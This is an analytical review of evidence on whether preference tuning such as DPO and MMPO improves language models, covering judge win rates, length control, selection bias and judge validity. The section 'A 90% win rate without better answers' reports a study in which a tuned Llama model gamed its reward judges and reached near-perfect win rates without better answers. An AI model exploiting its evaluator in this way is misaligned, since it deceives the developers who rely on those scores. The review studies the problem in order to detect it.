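Choosing the best of many noisy results overstates the true win rate. If all 15 checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest of their 15 measured win rates on 805 prompts would be about 3 points too high on average. The real overstatement should be smaller, because every checkpoint answered the same prompts. Either way, the overstatement is too small to explain a 64.5% win rate.

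Najafi and Fyshe also report a second set of figures that avoids most of this problem. These are win rates for the checkpoint that scored highest on ten language-understanding tests, a choice that doesn't depend on the judges. The table compares the two ways of choosing a checkpoint for DPO and for their own method, MMPO.

| Starting model | DPO, best win rate | DPO, most accurate checkpoint | MMPO, best win rate | MMPO, most accurate checkpoint |
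|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 16.3% | 6.2% | 68.1% | 61.9% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 71.8% | 57.1% | 67.5% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.5% | 46.6% | 67.3% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.5% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 57.1% |

The 8-billion-parameter DPO model beats its starting model by nearly the same margin in both columns, so this is one of the firmest results available. The 1-billion-parameter DPO model is roughly level with its starting model at best and slightly behind at the most accurate checkpoint. The smallest DPO model loses heavily however the checkpoint is chosen.

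These differences are much larger than sampling error, so they mostly reflect real changes during training. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the 360-million-parameter DPO model won 71.8% of the time after one pass through the data and 53.2% after five. The 1-billion-parameter model trained with MMPO reached a win rate of 62% to 67% within two passes but ended at 51% to 54%. Evaluating only the final checkpoint would have shown a much smaller gain in both cases.

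The usual validation metric predicted these win rates poorly. It measures how often the tuned model scores the stored preferred answer above the rejected one, and it was best at $\beta = 0.01$ for every model. At that setting, the 1-billion-parameter DPO model's win rate fell from about 45% to 12% as training continued. A developer who relied on the metric would have chosen a setting that made the model worse than its starting point, at least according to these judges.

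SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, did no better at small sizes. Its win rate peaked at about 37% for the smallest model and 41% for the next smallest. Najafi and Fyshe point out that SimPO's developers had tested it only by updating all the weights of 8-billion-parameter models, so these poor results may not apply to the setting it was designed for.

The study reports only length-controlled win rates, so it shows that several tuned models win after the correction, but not how much of the original margin the correction removed.

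### When the judge labelled the training data

The highest win rate, 83.3%, comes from the smallest test, in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*. The starting model was a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 with some extra pretraining on plain text. The researcher applied DPO to it using 89 pairs of short Chinese texts, then had the judge compare 24 pairs of new answers to 8 prompts outside the training set, with each pair shown in both orders. The tuned model won 18 pairs, lost 2 and tied 4, with each tie counted as half a win.

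The published 95% interval runs from 70.8% to 93.8%, but it appears to treat the 24 pairs as independent even though they share 8 prompts. If the pairs from each prompt carried no more information than a single pair, the lower end would be about 62%, so the win would still be clear.

The win is harder to interpret because the same model, GLM-5.3-Flash, chose the preferred answers for training and judged the result. The researcher first tested the judge on 16 pairs with known answers, and it got all 16 right. This shows that the judge can detect obvious differences, but not that people share its preferences, which the paper lists as an open question.

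This judge also tended to prefer the shorter answer, the reverse of the usual length bias. That favored the tuned model, whose median answer was 151 characters, compared with 237 for the starting model. Among pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 characters, the tuned model's win rate was 76.5%.

The paper reports 16 such pairs, which cannot be right if ties count as half a win, because 16 pairs can produce 75.0% or 78.1% but nothing in between. A score of 13 out of 17 would give 76.5%. In that case, the tuned model must have won all seven remaining pairs, where the lengths differed most.

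A later version of the model, trained with an added supervised fine-tuning term to stop its answers from shrinking, shows the same pattern. It won 77.1% of the time overall, but 68.8% on the 16 pairs of similar length and 7.5 out of 8 on the rest. Brevity probably contributed to both versions' wins. On the pairs of similar length, the later version's advantage is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Those pairs are also only loosely matched, since their lengths could differ by up to 100 characters and the typical answer has only 150 to 240.

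Some of the improvement still looks real. The starting model often repeated itself, and the repetition rate fell from 0.114 to zero in the first tuned model. Most readers would welcome that change, but a starting model with such an obvious fault is unusually easy to beat.

### Raw and length-controlled results side by side

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful data on length. It reports AlpacaEval 2 win rates with and without the length correction, using GPT-4.1 as the judge and GPT-4 Turbo as the fixed opponent. All the starting models had been through supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the effect of plain DPO.

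| Starting model | Preference data | Raw win rate, before and after | Length-controlled, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback | 10.2% → 16.8% | 3.7% → 9.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Argilla | 10.2% → 12.2% | 3.7% → 2.9% |
| Mistral 7B | UltraFeedback | 1.2% → 4.7% | 2.4% → 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | UltraFeedback | 1.0% → 3.6% | 0.2% → 2.4% |

In the second row, DPO on Argilla's set of about 7,000 pairs may have had no effect on either measure. Llama's raw win rate rose by 2.0 points, equivalent to going from 82 to 98 wins on 805 prompts, but the margin of error is about ±3.1 points. The controlled rate fell by 0.8 points, with a margin of roughly ±1.7. These changes are too small to show that the raw gain came entirely from longer answers.

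With the larger UltraFeedback dataset, DPO improved the same starting model by 6.6 points without length control and 5.6 points with it. Both gains were well outside sampling error. About 86% of the gain remained with length control, slightly more than in any of the six comparisons by Shinoda and colleagues described earlier.

This result is also a partial replication. Najafi and Fyshe appear to have used the same Llama 3 starting model as Pang and colleagues, one released by SimPO's developers. Both teams trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, though Najafi and Fyshe added another dataset. The benchmark figures imply a length-controlled direct win rate of about 73%, compared with the 64.5% that Najafi and Fyshe measured. The conversion is rough when the opponent wins more than 90% of the time, so the difference means little. But the tuned model wins after a length correction under both sets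 of judges.

Pang and colleagues also tested other tuning methods, including their own, MixDPO, which first applies DPO to pairs whose answers differ clearly in score, then uses supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers from the remaining pairs. Their main tables contain 28 comparisons of a tuned model with its starting model, and correcting for length reversed the result in six.

| | Controlled win rate rose | Controlled win rate fell |
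|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate rose | 21 | 1 |
| Raw win rate fell | 5 | 1 |

With length control, 26 of 28 tuned models beat their starting models, compared with 22 of 28 without it. People usually expect this correction to reduce gains.

Five apparent losses became gains after the correction, mostly because the starting model's own win rate fell. All five involve Llama, which dropped from 10.2% to 3.7%. The KTO-tuned model, for example, only went from 4.0% to 4.3%, but that was enough to beat Llama's lower rate. All 14 Llama comparisons rely on that 3.7%, which the regression estimated from only 82 wins. If the true figure were 5%, near the limit of sampling error, 10 of the 14 tuned models would beat it instead of 12.

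Length control also shrank the differences between methods. With UltraFeedback, MixDPO raised Llama's raw win rate by 26.5 points but its length-controlled rate by only 10.7. Its lead over plain DPO fell from 19.9 points to 5.1. On Arena-Hard, plain DPO scored higher than MixDPO (20.4% to 16.6%), and both were far above the starting model's 3.9%. The evidence here that both methods beat the starting model is much stronger than the evidence that either method beats the other.

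### What human raters found

In *TUR-DPO*, Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare answers from a supervised fine-tuned starting model and several tuned versions with answers from the same opponent. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their method, TUR-DPO, adds a score for the structure of an answer's reasoning to the DPO loss and gives uncertain training pairs less weight. Two people rated each of 200 items per task, and a further step resolved their disagreements.

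| Model | Dialogue, people | Dialogue, LLM judge | Summaries, people | Summaries, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.2% | – | 55.9% | – |
| DPO | 64.7% | 65.5% | 60.5% | 61.2% |
| TUR-DPO | 67.2% | 67.9% | 64.1% | 64.8% |

In human evaluations, DPO raised the starting model's win rate by 6.5 points on dialogue and 4.6 points on summaries. A version tuned with PPO had even higher win rates, at 67.9% and 63.7%. Humans labeled the preference data for both tasks, so the training pairs did not reflect an LLM's preferences, although the researchers used a judge's win rate to help choose checkpoints.

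The sample is too small to confirm the DPO gains on its own. Each gain has a margin of error of almost 10 points, or somewhat less if the raters saw the same items for every model. All three tuned models beat the starting model on both tasks. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than six independent wins would be, because all six comparisons rely on the same two starting-model scores.

Comparing the two models directly would have required fewer ratings. The dialogue figures imply that people would prefer the DPO model to its starting model about 57% of the time. Detecting a 57% win rate with 80% probability takes roughly 400 direct comparisons. Detecting the same improvement by comparing each model with a fixed opponent takes nearly 900 ratings per model, or about 1,800 in total, if the errors are independent.

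The LLM judge's win rates for both DPO and TUR-DPO were within a point of the human ones, which is good evidence that the judge did not greatly inflate the tuned models' scores. The main results omit its win rate for the starting model, so they don't show whether it inflated the gain. The judge's preferences correlated slightly less with people's on the starting model's answers (0.57) than on the DPO model's (0.61), so its errors may have differed between the two. Abas and colleagues also found that judges sometimes rewarded fluent but poorly supported claims that people marked down.

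The result also depends on the opponent, which the paper describes as "a strong LLM baseline". A small supervised fine-tuned model beat it on both tasks, so either the opponent was weaker than that description suggests or the raters valued something the small model did well, such as matching the dataset's usual length and tone. The paper did not correct for length, and people, like LLM judges, can favour longer answers.

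### Which controls were missing

The table lists the main comparisons. Results with an arrow are win rates against a fixed opponent before and after tuning, and the others are the tuned model's win rates against its starting model.

| Study | Starting model and method | Test size | Judge | Controls | Result | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jindal and colleagues | LLaDA 8B, KTO on kto-mix-14k | About 750 prompts | GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini | Both orders, two-judge vote | 63.1% | Length, style, judge from another company, people |
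| Jindal and colleagues | LLaDA 8B, KTO on UltraFeedback | 2,000 prompts | GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini | Both orders, two-judge vote | 61.4% | Length, style, judge from another company, people |
| Najafi and Fyshe | Llama 3 8B, DPO | 805 prompts | GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Random order, length, two companies' judges | 64.5% | Style, people |
| Najafi and Fyshe | Llama 3.2 1B, MMPO | 805 prompts | GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Random order, length, two companies' judges | 62% after one pass, 67.3% at best | Style, people |
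| *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* | Qwen3 0.6B, DPO | 24 pairs from 8 prompts | GLM-5.3-Flash | Both orders, subset of similar length | 83.3%, or 76.5% on the subset | Style, independent judge, people |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, DPO on UltraFeedback | 805 prompts | GPT-4.1 | Random order, length | 3.7% → 9.4% | Style, second judge, people |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, DPO on Argilla | 805 prompts | GPT-4.1 | Random order, length | 3.7% → 2.9% | Style, second judge, people |
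| Abas and colleagues | 7B to 8B models, DPO on dialogue | 200 items | People | Two raters per item | 58.2% → 64.7% | Length, style |
| Abas and colleagues | 7B to 8B models, DPO on summaries | 200 items | People | Two raters per item | 55.9% → 60.5% | Length, style |

None of these results is corrected for formatting or tone. That is a serious omission, because correcting for length leaves most of a judge's preference for bold text in place.

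Judges independent of the training labels are nearly as rare. Three of the five studies trained models on UltraFeedback, which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored, and all three used at least one OpenAI judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only named judge from a different company than the model that supplied the labels, and its verdicts are reported only as part of an average. Publishing its win rates separately would allow a check for leakage without collecting new verdicts.

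### Why published wins may be unrepresentative

Five studies are too few to estimate how often a win survives stricter judging, and they are not a random sample. Four of them propose a new tuning method, and the fifth is mainly about reducing artificial-sounding prose. Researchers have little reason to publish a method that fails to beat its starting model.

The results fit this concern. Every method the researchers proposed beat its starting model in its main reported version. The losses came from methods included for comparison, such as DPO and SimPO in Najafi and Fyshe's study, or from settings the researchers did not adopt. For example, moving more training pairs from DPO to supervised fine-tuning cut MixDPO's raw win rate with Llama from 36.7% to 2.6%, far below the starting model's 10.2%. A paper that presented only the chosen setting would not have shown how easily the gain could disappear.

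Results for comparison methods aren't an unbiased sample either, because researchers usually know their own method best and may spend more effort tuning it. Najafi and Fyshe searched for good settings for all three of their methods but could not reproduce SimPO's reported advantage over DPO. Pang and colleagues found that SimPO scored higher than DPO (24.7% to 19.5% after length control) when both started from the stronger instruction-tuned Llama, but lower when both started from the supervised fine-tuned Llama trained on UltraFeedback.

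How much selective publication distorts a win rate depends on the true margin and the size of the test. Suppose there are no ties and researchers publish only when the tuned model's win rate is significantly above 50%.

| True win rate | Comparisons | Chance of a significant win | Average published win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 805 | 21% | 54.4% |
| 60% | 805 | Nearly 100% | 60.0% |
| 60% | 24 | 10% | 78% |

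On a benchmark of 805 prompts, selective publication more than doubles a 2-point margin over 50% but leaves a 10-point margin unchanged. Results such as Llama 3's 64.5% are therefore fairly safe from this distortion, but a published win rate of 54% could easily reflect a true rate of 52%. With only 24 comparisons, even a true win rate of 60% would be published as 78% on average, so Qwen3's 83.3% is not a reliable estimate of the typical gain.

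That study did take an unusual precaution against selective reporting. Its researcher set acceptance rules in advance, published four failed attempts to make the writing sound more natural, and described three later DPO models that broke the rules on length or style. But those three models were not judged, so the paper has win rates only for the two that passed. Judging the rejected models would have shown whether a model with obvious faults could still win.

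## Does a win rate that survives show that the tuned model is better?

The corrections so far test whether a win rate is robust, meaning it stays about the same under other reasonable judging choices. A robust win rate may still not be valid, meaning it may not track what users or developers want from the model. For example, the 63.1% win rate Jindal and colleagues reported for LLaDA holds in both answer orders and with two judges. But if both judges reward a confident tone that users don't care about, it doesn't show that the tuned model is better.

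Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, separate the two ideas by editing what the judge reads. If $J(x)$ is the judge's verdict on a text $x$, and $Tx$ is the text after an edit, they measure

$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)], \qquad R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(Tx)]$$

Invariance, $S$, measures whether a judge keeps its verdict after edits that leave the correct verdict unchanged, such as new formatting. Sensitivity, $R$, measures whether its verdict changes after edits that change the correct one. A judge that gave every text the same verdict would have perfect invariance and no sensitivity, and Chen and colleagues prove that neither number limits the other. Swapping the order of two answers or padding one with extra words tests only invariance. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) makes the related criticism that research on LLM judges has mostly examined whether verdicts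 look plausible, match other measures and stay the same on repetition.

### Style and factual errors

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tested whether judges' preferences match other measures of quality. They compared post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B and a few other models on Arena-Hard, and changed the judge prompt so that the judge rated the answers on five criteria as well as overall. Averaged over four judges, the models' overall scores correlated at 0.999 with their scores for style, 0.963 with completeness, 0.881 with correctness, 0.727 with safety and 0.114 with conciseness.

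The 0.999 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same judge gave both the style score and the overall verdict. If the judge preferred a model for any reason and then rated its style highly, the correlation would be the same. Correctness also correlated strongly with the verdict, as it would if the better models were more accurate and also wrote better.

Feuer and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They altered one feature at a time in the answers of a DPO-tuned Llama 3 model and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. The last column shows what a 40% win rate would become after each relative fall.

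| Edit | Fall in score | A 40% win rate would become |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% | 36.8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% | 34.8% |
| Answer made as short as possible | 63% | 14.8% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% | 1.6% |

A judge that scores this way could favor a tuned model for its more agreeable tone even if its answers contained more errors. However, the edits differ in size, since one wrong fact leaves most of an answer intact while sarcasm affects every sentence. People might also mark down an obnoxious answer more than one with an error they hadn't noticed. Testing whether they score differently from the judge would require showing them the same edited answers.

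Replacing Arena-Hard's questions with ones from non-technical Reddit forums, such as AskHistorians, barely changed the ranking of models. Feuer and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores depend little on knowledge of a particular field. We would also expect this result if some models were better at most things.

### Does preference tuning have to improve knowledge?

Feuer and colleagues compared eight leading models' results on two benchmarks with known answers, HELM and LiveBench, with their results on two based on preferences, Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena.

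| | HELM | LiveBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (LLM judge) | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena (human votes) | 0.68 | 0.65 | – |

HELM and LiveBench correlated at 0.94 with each other. These figures are very imprecise because they come from only eight models. The 95% interval around 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9.

Preference tuning aims to produce answers people prefer, and it can make answers clearer or better organised without adding to the model's knowledge. A weak link with knowledge tests may therefore not be a failure. In the table, human votes also correlated only moderately with HELM and LiveBench, so part of the weak link may reflect what people value rather than a fault in the judge.

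But the reply doesn't justify claims that go beyond preference. Feuer and colleagues cite papers that claimed better reasoning or accuracy while relying mainly or entirely on judge benchmarks, and those claims need tests of reasoning or accuracy. The reply also justifies only a failure to improve the model's knowledge. If tuning makes the model's answers less accurate, users may be worse off even if they prefer those answers, because they often can't spot the errors.

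To check for such losses, Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing tests with known answers into SOS-Bench. The benchmark has 152,380 data points and covers world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They then compared three supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B before and after DPO on UltraFeedback.

| Fine-tuning data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
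|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

All three models improved on Arena-Hard and lost world knowledge. The Magpie model's gain implies that the judge would prefer it to its starting model about 76% of the time, yet its knowledge score fell by 1.8 points. The knowledge losses are small but larger than sampling error, while the changes in instruction following are within sampling error. The Magpie model also became clearly safer, so whether it is better overall depends on how much a user values safety, knowledge and the qualities the judge rewards.

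These results come from one preference dataset. GPT-4 supplied the dataset's scores and GPT-4 Turbo judged Arena-Hard, so preference leakage may have inflated the Arena-Hard gains. Some other tuning methods, notably ORPO, did better than DPO in this experiment, but none beat the starting models on every measure.

### What newer judges can detect

Judges have become much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, where each pair of answers has an objectively correct choice, and on MT-Bench, where the labels record human preferences. The table shows how often six of the judges matched the labels, excluding MT-Bench pairs that people called ties.

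| Judge | JudgeBench (correctness) | MT-Bench (preference) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 67.6% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.1% | 83.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.1% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 84.9% |

The judges differ by 29 points on correctness but only 4 on human preference, so a judge's agreement with people is weak evidence that it can tell which answer is right. GPT-4o mini, the judge in the editing experiment, does only moderately better than guessing on JudgeBench, so a current judge would probably penalise factual errors more heavily than it did.

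The first four judges in the table also judged several of the comparisons between tuned models and their starting models. JudgeBench is difficult, and these judges would make fewer mistakes on easier prompts, but their verdicts are weak evidence that a tuned model is more accurate.

Norman and colleagues also report that no judge's Cohen's kappa with human preferences on MT-Bench exceeded 0.51, and they attribute the gap between kappa and the agreement percentages to chance. Chance can't explain all of it, because correcting Gemini's 84.9% for a one-in-three chance of matching would still give a kappa of 0.77. The rest probably comes from ties, which the percentages leave out and kappa apparently includes.

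Judges that do better on JudgeBench may still miss subtler changes in meaning. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, seven judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Chen and colleagues edited the claims, and human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. When the researchers set each judge's threshold to give an invariance of at least 0.90, the judges averaged 0.945 on invariance but only 0.319 on sensitivity, so they missed about two thirds of the edits that should have changed their verdicts.

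All seven judges responded less to changes in how strongly a claim was worded, such as dropping "may", than to changes in how much it covered, such as extending it from one place to all similar places. The average difference in sensitivity was 0.121. Preference tuning can make a model sound more certain, and if a judge doesn't react when an answer overstates its evidence, that fault won't lower the tuned model's win rate. The exact figures may not apply to chat answers, though, since the judges assessed single claims rather than choosing between two replies.

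### A 90% win rate without better answers

The clearest case of a robust but invalid win rate comes from a March 2026 study by researchers at Meta and Yale, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The researchers chose OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model, as the "gold-standard" judge and used its scores as the measure of true quality. The experiment had three stages.

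1. The gold-standard judge scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used its scores to train smaller judges based on Qwen3. Some of these judges gave a score directly, while others first learned to imitate the larger judge's reasoning.
2. The smaller judges supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning on three instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.
3. The gold-standard judge scored the tuned models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

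When the training judge did not reason, each tuned model eventually scored close to 9 with that judge, but its score from the gold-standard judge fell. Larger training judges only delayed this, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

With the main reasoning judges, both scores rose. The gold-standard scores improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. But when the researchers inspected more than 100 examples, they found throughout that the tuned Llama 3.1 8B model had learned to exploit a weakness in the judges instead of serving users better.

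It also worked on Arena-Hard's second version, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table gives win rates for two Llama 3.1 8B models, one tuned with a judge that scores answers one at a time and the other with a judge that compares them in pairs. The opponent was Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts.

| Training judge | Creative writing, raw | Creative writing, style-controlled | Hard prompts, raw | Hard prompts, style-controlled |
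|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores single answers | 85.6% | 89.6% | 34.4% | 39.1% |
| Compares pairs | 99.2% | 90.8% | 97.2% | 86.2% |

With style control, OpenAI's much stronger o3 scored 92.4% on creative writing and 86.8% on hard prompts. An 8-billion-parameter model nearly matched both scores without giving better answers. Style control did not expose this problem and even raised the smaller model's win rates.

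Agreement with the gold-standard judge on ordinary answers did not signal these failures in advance. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge behind the first row of the table had an agreement score of 85.9 and led to a failure that the gold-standard judge rewarded. A 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason had a higher score, 87.8, and led to a failure that the gold-standard judge detected.

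The result doesn't mean that most preference tuning ends this way. The Qwen-based models did not reach similar win rates on Arena-Hard. Training also ran for up to 1,200 steps, with a judge scoring each new batch of answers, so the Llama models could be rewarded repeatedly for answers that exploited a weakness in the judge. Standard DPO doesn't allow this because it trains on a fixed set of stored answers. Most of the tuned models that beat their starting models under stricter judging used DPO or other methods that learn from stored answers, so this kind of failure is unlikely to explain their wins.

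### Why swapping or a second judge may not help

Arena-Hard already shows the judge each pair in both orders, but a misleading answer can mislead the judge in either position.

A second judge helps only if it doesn't share the first judge's weakness. In the Meta and Yale study, the gold-standard judge exposed the models trained with non-reasoning judges because it didn't share those judges' weakness. It failed to expose the Llama models trained with the judges that imitated it most closely, perhaps because those judges had learned its weaknesses along with its reasoning. GPT-4.1 was also misled, even though it wasn't used in the training. It comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b, so a judge from another company might have done better. Rewriting the judge's instructions did not solve the problem, even when the researchers added warnings about this behaviour.

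When judges share a weakness, their agreement can be mistaken for confirmation. Suppose two judges each pick the worse answer on 20 of 100 prompts. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 4 prompts, and they will agree on about 68. If they make the same 20 mistakes, they will agree on all 100, and the second judge will add no information. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities of language models, accordingly treats agreement with human experts as a separate requirement from agreement between judges.

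Reading a sample of answers is a quick safeguard. If a fault appears in a share $f$ of a model's answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ randomly chosen answers is $1-(1-f)^n$. Reading thirty answers gives a 96% chance of seeing a fault that affects one answer in ten.

### Checks that use no judge verdict

Tasks with known answers, such as mathematics problems or factual questions, can show whether tuning changed a model's accuracy. The evaluator should run the base and tuned models on the same questions and compare them question by question. If exactly one of the two models is right on 100 of 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the change in accuracy is about ±2 points. That is roughly the size of the knowledge losses Feuer and colleagues found after DPO, so a smaller test could easily miss such a loss.

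Most requests to a chatbot have no single right answer. MixEval tries to approximate them by matching real user queries with similar questions from existing tests that have reference answers. It still uses a language model to compare short answers with the reference answer, but this is easier than choosing the better of two essays.

Instruction-following tests such as IFEval, which has 541 prompts, check requirements that a program can verify, such as the format of an answer. A poor answer in the right format can pass, although sounding confident doesn't help. If a model passes 80% of the prompts, the margin of error is about ±3.4 points, so IFEval can detect only fairly large changes.

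AlignEval takes a less direct approach by testing how well a model judges other models' answers. Liu and colleagues based it on a comparison of two rankings of 15 models, one by how often GPT-4o preferred their Arena-Hard answers and the other by how well their own verdicts matched GPT-4o's. The two rankings had nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.971, when they excluded pairs on which GPT-4o changed its verdict after the answers swapped places. Including those pairs lowered the correlation to 0.793.

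The benchmark consists of 2,671 pairs with stable verdicts from GPT-4o. A second version uses labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the same pairs. A new model chooses the better answer in each pair and is scored on how well its choices match the stored labels, so no judge has to evaluate the new model's own answers. The table shows how well several benchmarks matched Chatbot Arena's style-controlled ranking of 23 models, alone and after averaging their rankings with IFEval's.

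| Benchmark | Judge needed for a new model | Correlation alone | With IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (lenient marking) | No | 0.919 | – |
| GPT-4o as judge on Arena-Hard prompts | Yes | 0.911 | 0.958 |
| Arena-Hard | Yes | 0.905 | 0.946 |
| AlignEval, Claude labels | No | 0.885 | 0.946 |
| AlignEval, GPT-4o labels | No | 0.856 | 0.946 |
| MixEval | Only for short answers | 0.816 | 0.900 |

IFEval alone ranked the models about as well as the benchmarks that rely on a judge. Combining it with AlignEval raised the correlation from 0.919 to 0.946, a small improvement for a sample of 23 models. These models also differ widely in ability, so the correlations are weak evidence that either test can distinguish a tuned model from its base.

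Another problem with using AlignEval for that comparison is that training a model to act as a judge could raise its score without improving its answers, as Liu and colleagues warn. Preference tuning might have a similar effect, because it also teaches a model to separate preferred answers from rejected ones. The labels also carry their source's preferences. The version with GPT-4o's labels ranked an earlier release of GPT-4o second, and the version with Claude's labels ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first.

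Blind human comparison, in which raters don't know which model wrote each answer, is the most direct test of whether people prefer the tuned model. However, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that human labels are often noisy, and *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports that a predictor using only surface features matched 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. Those voters may still have been judging content, since good answers often share surface features, but the votes alone can't show whether they were. If raters had time and sources to check facts, and were asked separately which answer is more accurate and which they prefer, the results would show whether a preferred model had become less accurate.
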